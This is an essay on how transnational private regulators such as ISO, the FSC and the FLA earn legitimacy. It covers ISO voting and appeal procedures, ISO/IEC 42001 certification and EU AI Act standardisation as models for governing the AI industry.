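# The legitimacy of transnational private regulation and its lessons for AI industry governance

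## What private regulation is and what can make it legitimate

In transnational private regulation, bodies outside government write rules for firms in many countries. Many of these bodies also enforce their rules, or approve others who do. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes technical and management standards that factories follow worldwide. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes accounting rules used by companies in much of the world. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) runs a label for timber from well-managed forests, and the Fair Labor Association (FLA) holds member companies to a code of conduct on working conditions. None of them can imprison people who break the rules. Scholars of law and political science have long studied whether such bodies have any right to make rules, and why firms and governments accept some of these bodies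 and ignore others. The subject gained new relevance in 2026, when Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a standards body for the most capable AI models.

Rule-making outside government is much older than any of these organisations. Medieval guilds did most of the regulation of trade, labour and production, as Scott notes in *Regulating Private Legislation*. *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (Mena and Palazzo, 2012) attributes the modern growth of private regulation across borders to markets spreading internationally faster than the regulation of business did. A clothing brand buys from a supplier who buys from other suppliers, some of them in countries whose governments cannot or will not police factories, and the law of the brand's home country has little effect there. Some companies, such as Nike, responded by writing codes for their own suppliers. Others joined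 with non-governmental organisations (NGOs), unions or universities to write rules for a whole industry, which Mena and Palazzo call a multi-stakeholder initiative. In forestry, for example, private schemes had certified no forest in 1993, but they had certified 124 million hectares by 2002 and 323 million by 2008, with more than fifty schemes operating side by side.

Companies take part because membership can weaken campaigns against their brands and reduce demands from activists, customers and investors. Once enough of an industry has joined, staying out also starts to make a firm look bad. Critics have long replied that much of this participation is for show. The worst case is capture, where the firms a rule-setter should be regulating control it instead.

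Black's 2008 article on regulation with no single centre, *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, defines regulation as a sustained attempt to change how others behave in order to deal with a collective problem, usually by combining rules with some means of enforcing them. This definition doesn't require a state, so a private body can regulate too, though its means of enforcement are weaker. Joining is voluntary, but a company that joins and then breaks the rules can lose its certificate (an outside body's written statement that it meets the standard) and have its name published. Large buyers also require their suppliers to meet the standard. Governments sometimes make companies follow private rules. Mena and Palazzo mention that Denmark and Sweden obliged state-owned companies to report under the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative,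 a private body for sustainability reports. The line between public and private regulation is therefore blurred in practice, and a small supplier with one big customer may have little choice about joining.

### Input, output and throughput

Theories of legitimacy try to explain why people should obey laws they dislike. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, divides the democratic answers into two kinds, using Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy ("by") means that decisions deserve obedience because they reflect the preferences of those who must live under them. Output legitimacy ("for") means that they deserve it because they deal with common problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot solve. A private regulator therefore has input legitimacy when people accept it because those affected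 had a say in making its rules, and output legitimacy when people accept it because the rules solve the problem they address.

Input and output legitimacy can differ widely, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose that twelve large shipping lines found a Battery Cargo Council to write rules for carrying lithium batteries, which sometimes catch fire. Only engineers from the twelve lines vote, and crews, dock workers and small carriers have no seat. The engineers know their subject, the rules are strict, and within five years fires at sea fall by four-fifths. The Council has high output legitimacy and almost no input legitimacy. After criticism, the founders open membership to forty organisations and let any one of them block a rule, which immediately improves input legitimacy. But when a new type of battery comes on the market, the forty members cannot agree on how to stow it, and fires become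 more frequent again.

Scharpf saw the same weakness in government by consensus. Consensus gives decisions strong input legitimacy, because people who have agreed to a decision have little reason to complain about it. But when interests conflict, seeking agreement may prevent any effective solution.

Accident figures don't measure all of output legitimacy. Scharpf also included safeguards that ensure power serves common interests rather than the special interests of office holders and their clients. If the Council reduced fires by requiring equipment that only its twelve founders could afford, small carriers would still have a grievance, however large the reduction. Mena and Palazzo describe this danger in real schemes, where large companies may push for standards too costly for smaller rivals.

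Throughput legitimacy is acceptance that a body earns because its procedure was open, fair and properly followed. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued that scholars of the EU had neglected the process between membership and results, and added throughput as a third category, covering how efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation an institution's internal workings are. Schmidt describes this as governing "with the people", adding to Lincoln's "of the people, by the people, for the people". Much of throughput legitimacy depends on due process, the fixed steps a rule-setter must take before adopting a rule, such as publishing a draft and answering comments.

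The Battery Cargo Council could have or lack throughput legitimacy under either membership. Twelve engineers who publish every draft, reply to each comment in writing and keep to their own timetable would score well, even if a forty-member assembly whose chair rewrites the text the night before the vote would score badly. Schmidt thought that the three kinds of legitimacy could reinforce one another. That is plausible for some reforms, since good comments from outsiders do improve rules, but much less plausible for others, such as giving each of the Council's forty members a veto.

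### Deserving acceptance and getting it

Arguments about private regulators often switch between two meanings of "legitimate". *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes them. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has that right. Moral argument bears on the normative question, while the sociological question requires observing whether firms follow the rules, whether governments refer to them, and whether campaigners recommend the label or attack it.

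Black defines legitimacy in the sociological sense, following Mark Suchman, as a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of some social group. People may accept an organisation because it serves their interests, because they think its aims or methods are right, or because they cannot imagine things otherwise. In Black's example, a timber supplier may accept the FSC because certification makes economic sense, while a shopper accepts it because sustainable forestry seems a good cause. Acceptance out of interest tends to be the most fragile, and acceptance by people who cannot imagine an alternative tends to be the most durable.

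A regulator can have legitimacy in either sense without the other. Ports and insurers might admire the Council of twelve engineers even if it has no right to bind crews whom nobody consulted. A scrupulous body might also deserve support and find no followers. As Black points out, regulators also try to win their audiences' support. They give way to some demands, try to reshape others, and attach themselves to organisations that people already respect. Their popularity is therefore rather weak evidence that they deserve support.

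*Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (Bernstein, 2011) defines political legitimacy as both the acceptance and the justification of shared rule by a community, because the reasons people have for accepting a rule overlap with the arguments that might justify it. A private regulator needs acceptance more than a ministry does, since a ministry can fall back on the law when people doubt it. The private regulator has to motivate people who may have no legal duty to heed it and who can often choose a competing standard.

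### Mena and Palazzo's seven criteria

"Had a say" and "solves the problem" are too loose to compare one body with another. Mena and Palazzo broke them into four criteria for input and three for output. They drew on deliberative democracy, which holds that decisions earn authority from open argument among the people they affect. They wrote the criteria with initiatives that include both companies and civil society in mind, so the list fits a board of technical experts or a federation of national organisations slightly less well.

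The first input criterion is inclusion, the involvement of those whom the issue affects. A long membership list does not guarantee inclusion. The EU Water Initiative, which aimed to bring water to sub-Saharan Africa, involved European organisations but too few African ones. Procedural fairness concerns how much say participants have in decisions. The FLA and the Ethical Trading Initiative, another body for labour standards, each balance their boards among three groups so that companies cannot simply outvote the rest. In the Kimberley Process, companies and civil society organisations were consulted, but only governments decided on the rules.

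The third input criterion, consensual orientation, is harder to observe. It means a willingness to change position when someone offers a better argument. Mena and Palazzo concede that organisations with different cultures and conflicting aims are unlikely to reach real consensus, so they settle for a culture of cooperation in which people can disagree reasonably rather than haggle over irreconcilable interests. The last criterion, transparency, is whether outsiders can find out how a rule was made, including the voting procedure and the distribution of power.

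The first criterion of output legitimacy is coverage, the number of relevant firms that the rules bind. Each large buyer that joins puts pressure on its suppliers and competitors to join too. Another criterion is efficacy, or how well the rules fit the problem. A standard can fail on efficacy because it requires too little or because it creates new problems. Mena and Palazzo cite the political scientist David Vogel, who describes how producers in developing countries, faced with costly standards designed for Western brands, came to treat private inspectors as adversaries and often tried to deceive them.

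Finally, enforcement concerns whether firms follow the rules in practice. Mena and Palazzo classify monitoring by who does it: the company itself, the initiative or one of its parties, a paid audit firm, or an independent civil society or governmental organisation. They expect the most from the independent organisation and the least from the company's own reports. They consider an audit firm less independent because it is paid.

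Mena and Palazzo worked with two kinds of legitimacy, so their list needs a small adjustment to fit Schmidt's three. Transparency belongs under throughput. Procedural fairness falls under both input and throughput, since the distribution of votes concerns input and the conduct of the meeting concerns throughput.

The criteria can also conflict. In the 1990s, companies, NGOs, unions and universities negotiated the FLA's code of conduct. They could not agree on living wages or on freedom of association in China, and the unions and some of the NGOs left the talks. Mena and Palazzo use the episode to illustrate how wider inclusion can make agreement harder and the resulting rules weaker. It is better evidence of the difficulty of agreement than of weaker rules, because there is no reason to think the companies would have adopted a living wage on their own. Criteria can also reinforce each other.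 Mena and Palazzo argue that transparency helps enforcement, because firms have more reason to comply when others can see whether they do. They reasoned from theory and examples, and left open how much weight each criterion deserves, which is a question for comparative studies of many schemes.

### Accountability and its audiences

A regulator can meet many of these criteria without being accountable to anyone. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European public authorities, Bovens complained that "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. Under this definition, an actor is accountable to a forum if it must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

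The definition excludes much of what people commonly call accountability. Publishing minutes on a website is transparency, which may help a forum do its work but doesn't create one. Inviting comments on a draft is participation rather than accountability, because an account is given after the decision. The consequences can be informal. Bovens counts a veto, a forced resignation or a ruined public reputation as well as a fine. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to act.

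Accountability is a concept made for ministers and agencies, and it is not obvious that it fits private regulators, which lack the backing of a parliament. Curtin and Senden's *Public Accountability of Transnational Private Regulation* (2011) argues that it can, and prefers it to legitimacy at large as the more manageable subject. The paper uses the term in two senses, which Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010) also discusses. As a virtue, accountability is a quality of behaviour: openness, fairness and a sense of responsibility. As a mechanism, it is an arrangement by which a rule-setter must explain itself to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The difference matters a great deal for private bodies because they can profess the virtue in every annual report without having built a mechanism. The Battery Cargo Council has a mechanism only when, for example, the ports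 that use its rules can call in its board each year, question it, and drop the rules if the answers do not satisfy them.

An accountability mechanism can also make an institution answer to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane observe that most global institutions already have some kind of accountability. The World Bank, for example, was highly accountable to its largest donor countries, but this did little for the people living with the results of its projects. Black adds a difficulty specific to regulation spread over many organisations. One body often writes the rules, another inspects, and a third punishes, so it is hard to blame the rule-writer for lax inspection or the inspector for a bad rule.

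Giving more groups a forum can alienate other groups, and Black's article is in large part a warning about this. A private regulator has several audiences, and their demands may be incompatible. The firms it regulates often want a board of their own people, technical experts, or both. Campaigners, and sometimes the governments whose help the regulator needs, want a board drawn from a much wider public. People who value a fair hearing want more procedural steps, while people who value speed want fewer. Black calls it a legitimacy dilemma when a change that wins over one audience drives away another.

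The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which oversees the internet's domain names, repeatedly changed its membership, structure and procedures, partly in response to conflicting demands. Black reports Jonathan Koppell's conclusion that it ended up with little legitimacy in anyone's eyes. NGOs have had a similar but less dramatic experience. Those that adopted financial audits and formal reporting could become more acceptable to governments but also more bureaucratic and more distant from the communities they meant to represent.

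Different groups' demands do not always create a dilemma, since some are compatible. Some regulators try to contain the conflict within their own structure, as the FSC does by dividing votes among business, environmental and social members. Others ignore some groups. Black expects a regulator to resist a group's demands when it does not depend on that group, when giving way would limit its freedom to act, and when the group cannot force it to comply. The example in 2008 was the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of bank supervisors from rich countries that did not then include China or India. Black offered this as a hypothesis and noted that little research existed on how private regulators respond to competing claims. If it is right, a body's dependence on others for money, recognition and enforcement is a better guide to whom it will listen to than its published list of stakeholders.

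### The missing public

A more basic objection concerns whom a private regulator acts for. A government answers to its citizens, and everyone knows roughly who they are. A private regulator's rules affect workers in one country, owners in another and buyers in a third, who share no parliament. Black finds it unclear on whose behalf transnational bodies act, which makes it difficult to say who should vote, who may complain, or which court could hear the complaint.

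The problem is worse under Scharpf's theory, which holds that a majority decision binds the losers only if the members feel enough common identity to trust the majority to consider the minority's welfare. Sawmill owners, conservationists and forest villagers on different continents have no such common identity, and counting their votes does not create one. Scharpf also thought private associations had little power to govern, because they depend either on voluntary compliance or on a state whose laws they can call on.

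Buchanan and Keohane agree that there is no global public, and they see no prospect of the conditions for global democracy in the foreseeable future. But they reject the inference that global institutions must therefore be illegitimate. Their argument starts from the purpose of calling an institution legitimate. People disagree deeply about justice, yet they need some institutions that none of them would have designed in quite that form. A shared standard of legitimacy lets them support such an institution for moral reasons without first settling the disagreement. If everyone insisted on full justice first, the institutions that might advance justice would never get the support they need. Buchanan and Keohane therefore propose a standard more demanding than mutual advantage but less demanding than justice or full democracy.

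Buchanan and Keohane's proposed standard for legitimacy, the Complex Standard, includes the continuing consent of democratic states and three substantive conditions. The institution should not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, it should deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly surpass, and it should follow its own declared procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane weigh these three conditions together, so a body may fall short on one and still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough.

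The remaining part requires that outsiders be able to get enough information to judge the institution, and that they be able to challenge the terms on which it answers for itself, including the choice of who may hold it to account. Critics may be unable to prove that an institution breaks its own rules, but they can usually tell whether it refuses to supply the facts. Buchanan and Keohane compare the sceptical outsider to someone buying a used car, who has reason to distrust a seller who won't let a mechanic look under the bonnet.

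Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for institutions such as the World Trade Organization, whose design and major actions need the consent of states. Private regulators are not created by treaty. Their nearest equivalent to state consent is endorsement, a public authority's decision to give a private rule legal effect in its territory, and many private rules never receive it. The other conditions transfer more easily, since any rule-setter can follow its own procedures and open its records to scrutiny. In a later lecture, Keohane adapted the standard to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics, so he at least thought it could apply beyond the institutions it was written for.

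Bernstein argues that a standard philosophers work out may have little to do with what audiences demand, and that these demands vary by field. Private bodies that make social and environmental rules face far stricter democratic expectations than intergovernmental bodies in the same field, and stricter ones than private bodies that make economic rules. A forestry label that fully met the Complex Standard could still lose its supporters because they expected votes. Buchanan and Keohane's reply to the missing-public objection is a good one on the right to rule, but it does not explain how a private regulator can win acceptance from people who demand more than the standard requires.

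### Five questions for any private regulator

Much of this theory comes down to matters that one can look up in a body's statutes, accounts and record.

1. Who votes? This is the plainest test of input legitimacy. The answer has to separate those who decide from those whom the body merely consults, and it has to include the weight of each vote, because a group with one seat in twelve has a voice and very little else.

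2. What procedure binds the body? Throughput legitimacy depends on steps that the rule-setter fixed in advance and cannot drop when they become inconvenient. A promise to consult widely is worth less than a duty to publish each draft and answer the comments, since an outsider can show that the body has breached the duty.

3. Who pays? Mena and Palazzo have no separate criterion for money, though it lies behind their distrust of paid auditors. The same reasoning applies to the rule-writers. A body that lives on the fees of a few large members has cause to keep them content, and capture of that kind can happen without a single vote changing hands.

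4. Who checks compliance? Output legitimacy fails if firms can sign up and carry on as before. It matters whether the inspectors are independent of the firms they inspect, and also whether anyone inspects the inspectors. The term for that second layer is accreditation, the checking and approval of the bodies that certify or audit others.

5. Who can overrule it? Here Bovens's consequences take a concrete form. An appeal panel may be able to send a rule back, a government may decline to endorse it, or the members may be able to dismiss the board. Bad publicity is a consequence too, but it lasts only as long as somebody keeps up the campaign.

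## ISO: national delegations, consensus votes and rights of appeal

Only national standards bodies vote at ISO, one for each member country. Some are government agencies, such as the Standardization Administration of China, and others are private associations, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). A company, trade union or consumer group that wants to change an international standard usually has to start on its country's "mirror committee", where the national body forms its position. National bodies must consider all the relevant interests in their country, though some do this better than others.

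ISO shares its procedure with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a sister organisation for electrical and electronic engineering. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the current rules, which came into force on 5 October 2026.

### From proposal to publication

Technical committees and their subcommittees develop ISO's standards. A national body can join any of them as a participating member, which must vote and contribute to meetings, or as an observer, which receives documents and may comment. A participating member that fails to vote gets a reminder and becomes an observer if it doesn't give a satisfactory answer within four weeks.

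A standard starts as a written proposal, which may come from a national body, another committee or an outside organisation that ISO admits as a liaison. The participating members normally have twelve weeks to vote on it. The proposal needs approval from two-thirds of those voting, and at least five members (four in small committees) must name experts to draft the standard, so a proposal with wide support can still fail if too few members are willing to work on it.

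The experts prepare a working draft. Those appointed by national bodies serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their country. When the experts agree on a text, it goes to the whole committee, whose members have at least eight weeks to comment. The committee must respond to every comment, and it may circulate several drafts before the chair finds that there is consensus.

Consensus means general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. It doesn't require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide which interests are important enough to count, and they may record an objection and carry on. The chair has no vote but has considerable power through this role in judging consensus.

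The next version, the enquiry draft, goes to every national body for a twelve-week vote, including those not on the committee. A country that votes no has to give technical reasons. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, ISO publishes it. Otherwise the revised text usually goes out as a final draft for a further six-week vote, when it is too late for technical changes. A project that takes more than 36 months to reach this last stage is automatically cancelled unless it gets an extension, which can be granted only once and for up to a year. ISO (2026) told its members in a circular that this timetable was stricter than the one it replaced.

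These fixed steps give ISO a strong claim to throughput legitimacy, but outsiders have trouble checking whether a committee followed them. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 Oxford interview study by Roberts and Ziosi, found very little public information about who proposes standards and who takes part in drafting them.

### The voting rule in numbers

An enquiry draft or final draft is approved only if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than one-quarter of the votes cast by all national bodies are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count.

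Suppose thirty participating members vote, 21 for and 9 against. Support is 70 per cent, which meets the two-thirds requirement. But 30 per cent of the votes are negative, which is over the one-quarter limit, so the draft fails if no other country votes. With thirty voters, it could have passed with at most seven negative votes. It would pass if six countries outside the committee also voted yes, because nine out of 36 is exactly one-quarter. It would also pass if two of the nine opponents abstained instead.

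| Participating members (for–against) | Other national bodies (for–against) | Support among participating members | Negative share of all votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–9 | none vote | 70% | 9 of 30 (30%) | fails |
| 21–9 | 6–0 | 70% | 9 of 36 (25%) | passes |
| 21–7, two abstain | none vote | 75% | 7 of 28 (25%) | passes |
| 24–6 | 0–3 | 80% | 9 of 33 (27%) | fails |
| 19–11 | 20–0 | 63% | 11 of 50 (22%) | fails |

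The last two rows show that three outside countries can block a draft that four-fifths of the committee supports, but outside support cannot save a draft that lacks the support of two-thirds of the committee. A fairly small minority can therefore veto a draft if it votes together and can state technical reasons. The rule is less useful to countries without experts in the subject. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that delegations from the Global South often abstained because they took less part in the work, and an abstention has the same effect on the count as not voting.

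### Appeals

A participating member can appeal against a committee's decision, for example on the ground that it would harm international trade, safety, health or the environment. An appeal against a subcommittee's decision goes to its parent committee. The member can then appeal to the technical management board, which supervises all the committees and must hear both sides, and finally to ISO's council, which has twelve weeks to decide.

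An appeal about a draft is admissible only if it raises a question of principle or if the draft could damage ISO's or IEC's reputation. Work on the draft continues during the appeal, up to and including the final vote. Only national bodies can appeal, so a consumer group that loses the argument in its national committee cannot take its case to ISO. The appeals process meets Bovens's definition of an accountability mechanism because the forum can question a committee and reverse its decision. But the forum consists of ISO's own members, so it offers little to anyone who objects to ISO as a whole.

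### Why governments use international standards

ISO standards are voluntary until a law or a contract makes them compulsory. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which took effect with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, gave governments a strong reason to adopt them. Under Article 2.4, a government that writes a technical regulation must base it on relevant international standards, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation pursues such an aim and follows an international standard, the WTO presumes that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade unless a complaining country shows otherwise.

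The European Union lost a dispute over this duty in 2002. It had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, while an international food standard allowed related species to use the name with a qualifier, such as the country of origin. Peru, which exported one of those species, brought the complaint. The standard came from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an intergovernmental body, but the same article covers ISO's work. The article's exceptions are broad, however, and Roberts and Ziosi note that national rules still diverge in practice.

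The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade does not list approved standards bodies. In 2000 the committee in charge of the agreement adopted six principles for developing international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. ISO and IEC say their Directives safeguard these principles. The WTO's Appellate Body relied on the principles in a 2012 dispute about "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, when it refused to treat the parties to a dolphin conservation agreement as an international standards body because other countries could join only by invitation.

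Good procedure therefore gives a standards body legal weight as well as respect. It also brings ISO closer to the state consent that Buchanan and Keohane ask of global institutions, although governments consented before the standards were written. European law goes further by giving some standards direct legal effect, including those under the EU's AI Act.

### Who gets the standard they want

An international standard can be expensive for firms whose products don't already fit it. *The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, reports a survey of American and western European firms about standard-setting at ISO and IEC. The European firms more often learned of planned standards early and more often succeeded in changing them, even though the American firms had plenty of money and expertise.

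Büthe and Mattli attributed the difference to how well national systems fit the international one. ISO asks each country for a single position. European countries typically have one central standards body that is used to collecting the views of industry and passing them to ISO. In the United States, hundreds of organisations write standards, often in competition, and ANSI coordinates them only loosely. American firms therefore tended to hear about a project late, when the draft was already hard to change.

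The survey relied on firms' own reports of their influence, and it is at least fifteen years old. It is still good evidence that even when countries are formally equal, their influence depends heavily on how well they organise at home. It fits less well with Roberts and Ziosi's research on AI standards, in which interviewees described some large American technology companies as very influential. One explanation they gave is that a multinational can place experts on several national committees and so shape several countries' votes. Weak coordination in the United States matters less to a company that can also work through other countries' committees.

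National bodies' dues pay for most of the Geneva offices' work, and ISO also earns money by selling its standards, but whoever sends the experts must pay for their time and travel. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend eighty hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another thought a newcomer would need more than eighteen months to become comfortable with the process. Interviewees most often said that small firms, civil society groups and the Global South were missing.

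### Packed meetings and the courts

Two American cases show why standards bodies have reason to guard against firms misusing their procedures. Both concern national organisations, not ISO.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that 46 US states had adopted by the time of the first case. The code required a device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler runs low on water. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices until a smaller company, Hydrolevel, brought out one with a time delay and won over an important customer. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chair of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He helped draft an inquiry to ASME about time delays, and the subcommittee's chair prepared a reply that made Hydrolevel's device look unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the reply to discourage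 customers from buying it.

Hydrolevel sued, and in *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, even though ASME had not approved its volunteers' scheme and gained nothing from it. The volunteers had acted with ASME's apparent authority, and the Court thought ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuse.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, a model code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 members of the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the code, were due to vote on a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit, led by Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting. They paid the recruits' expenses and told them where to sit and how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.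 Indian Head, whose subsidiary made plastic conduit, appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel makers had got round the rules without breaking them.

Allied Tube argued that it had only lobbied for a law, which antitrust law permits. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a private association with commercially interested members is not a legislature. Firms may argue for their products in such a body, but they risk liability if they fill it with voters who share their interest in keeping a competitor out.

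After these rulings, standards bodies could lose a great deal of money if they failed to supervise their volunteers, and companies could lose as much by packing a vote. In 2004 Congress added an incentive by making standards bodies liable only for actual damages, instead of three times that amount, if they notify the authorities and work with openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus.

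Allied Tube's method would not work in an ISO ballot, where bringing in 230 new people would add no votes because each national body has only one. It might work in a national mirror committee, which is one reason national bodies' own rules matter. The Hydrolevel problem is harder to rule out. ISO's chairs must set aside their national position, but an expert may find it much harder to set aside an employer's interests.

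### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate shows

The best-known AI standard from this system is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work on AI. The *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the two organisations' joint committee on information technology, describes the standard as aligned with the approach of ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used standard for information security.

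An organisation that wants to comply with the standard has to adopt an AI policy and decide who is responsible for what. It has to assess the risks of its AI systems, choose how to treat those risks, and assess the systems' possible effects on individuals and society. It must keep records, carry out internal audits, have senior management review the results and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls, covering subjects such as data, documentation and suppliers, and the organisation has to justify leaving any of them out. The standard applies equally to a company that trains models and to a hospital that buys them.

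Independent firms, not ISO, certify organisations, and accreditation bodies check those firms. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard on the competence and methods of auditors who certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. Certifiers therefore had no published international standard for this kind of audit in the first nineteen months after 42001 was published.

A certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system within the scope the organisation chose. It doesn't show that a model is safe. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no capability limit or minimum test score. Suppose two developers each have a model that can help a novice attack a company's network. One might decide the risk is too high and delay release, while the other accepts the risk, records its reasons and releases the model. Both could be certified, because the auditor examines how each company reached and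 documented its decision and doesn't test the model.

There is still a reasonable case for certifying organisations rather than models. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees pointed out that language models change constantly, so a model's certificate might lose its value soon after issue. A company's routines change more slowly. But customers may mistake the certificate for a safety rating, and sales departments have little reason to correct them.

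### Who sits on the AI committee

ISO/IEC 42001 came from JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC that first met in April 2018. In December 2020, ISO counted 31 participating members, 16 observers and six published standards. By September 2025, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the subcommittee had grown to 49 participating members, 26 observers and 40 publications, with another 61 projects under way. More than 800 experts were taking part.

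About a third of the member countries are developing countries, but few officers come from them. ANSI runs the secretariat, and the chair is an American, Wael William Diab. Of the nineteen posts in the business plan, the United States and Ireland each fill four, Japan fills three, and China and South Africa fill one each. Other European countries and Australia fill the rest. This doesn't prove bias, since officers have to act in an international capacity, but it does show which countries can afford to do the work.

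Outside organisations take part as liaisons. Those listed on ISO's page for the committee include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the OECD and two AI bodies with industry members, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI. Liaisons can comment and send people to working groups, but they cannot vote. Most of those listed can also propose new standards, and the OECD has already done so successfully. Judged by Mena and Palazzo's seven criteria, the committee does well on inclusion and rather worse on procedural fairness.

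The standards that the committee published in 2025 cover impact assessment, auditing, explainability, data quality and environmental sustainability. Standards for testing the newest systems are at a much earlier stage. At the committee's meeting in April 2026, Singapore put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls the first international standard for testing generative AI. It covers benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* lists the project as an approved work item for a Technical Specification, a document type ISO uses for subjects that are still developing. Seven months earlier, the committee's business plan had used the same number for a document on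 systems that keep learning, which was listed as five or more years away.

### Settled problems and fast-moving ones

Roberts and Ziosi argue that bodies like ISO should concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, where good practice is already fairly well established, and write standards for processes and management. They would leave "leading-edge" work, such as methods for evaluating the newest models, to faster organisations, including government AI safety institutes and industry groups such as MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers support. ISO would partner with these organisations and refer to their more detailed specifications.

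ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) dates the advisory group on an AI management standard to October 2019 and the approval of the project plan for 42001 to October 2020. Publication took another 38 months, during which ChatGPT was released. The new 36-month limit will not speed up the process much. The usual voting and comment periods for the proposal, committee draft, enquiry draft and final draft add up to 38 weeks, not counting the time needed to write the drafts and answer comments. The committee can shorten or skip some of these steps, but then it gives up part of what makes its standards acceptable.

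The content of standards can also lag behind the technology. In October 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release, the committee published a specification on unwanted bias in systems that classify things or predict numbers. Fairness is much harder to define for the text that chatbots produce. Roberts and Ziosi's case study of fairness in language models drew on fifty interviews. One interviewee said that a standard built on the American four-fifths rule, which compares how often employers select people from different groups, would be illegal to apply in Britain. Interviewees also found that wider participation slowed the work further because newcomers reopened questions that others had nearly settled, which is the problem Scharpf saw in government by consensus.

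Fairness is unusually contested, however, so the case may exaggerate how badly ISO would do on other subjects. Engineers in Britain and the United States are much more likely to agree on whether a model can break into a server. The objection about values is weaker for such tests, and the argument against ISO has to rest mainly on speed.

Participation has also changed since the interviews. Roberts and Ziosi heard that OpenAI was largely absent from formal standard-setting and had little experience of it or incentive to learn. By February 2026 the company had an AI standards lead, who appeared on a panel in India with people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and ISO's AI committee. In the panel transcript, Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said that standards had become a priority for Google DeepMind, which had not invested heavily in them before,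 because regulation already referred to standards that did not yet exist. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum thought that some best practices for frontier AI were ready to become formal standards. If that is right, the line between leading-edge and trailing-edge problems moves quickly, and ISO needs to follow it more closely than it has so far.

Roberts and Ziosi give a good reason for rejecting the internet as a precedent for bypassing ISO. Newer and faster organisations wrote the internet standards that people used, but companies adopt those standards because their products won't connect without them. An unsafe model works without a safety standard, so companies need pressure from governments or customers to adopt one. ISO already has the recognition and certification system that can supply that pressure.

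The division of labour they propose has a drawback to which they give too little weight. Suppose an ISO standard requires developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, and a consortium of developers chooses the tests and the passing score. Dozens of countries would have voted on the duty to evaluate, to which few people object, but the companies that sell the models would decide how dangerous a model may be, under whatever voting rules and rights of appeal their consortium had.

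## European standards for the AI Act: private rules with legal effect

The European Union also leaves technical detail to private standards bodies, but it can give their texts legal effect. Its AI Act obliges providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to manage risks, check their data for bias and keep the system accurate and secure. The Act gives few details on how to do this. The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), two private associations of national standards bodies with members in 34 countries, are supposed to supply those details.

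This division of labour dates from 1985, when the EU began to limit its product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the details to standards. Until the AI Act, those standards dealt with product safety, such as how easily a toy may catch fire. Now they also have to protect fundamental rights. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that the EU has handed public decisions to private bodies that industry dominates.

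### From request to legal effect

A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The request lists the subjects and sets a deadline. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission left out ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant in ETSI.

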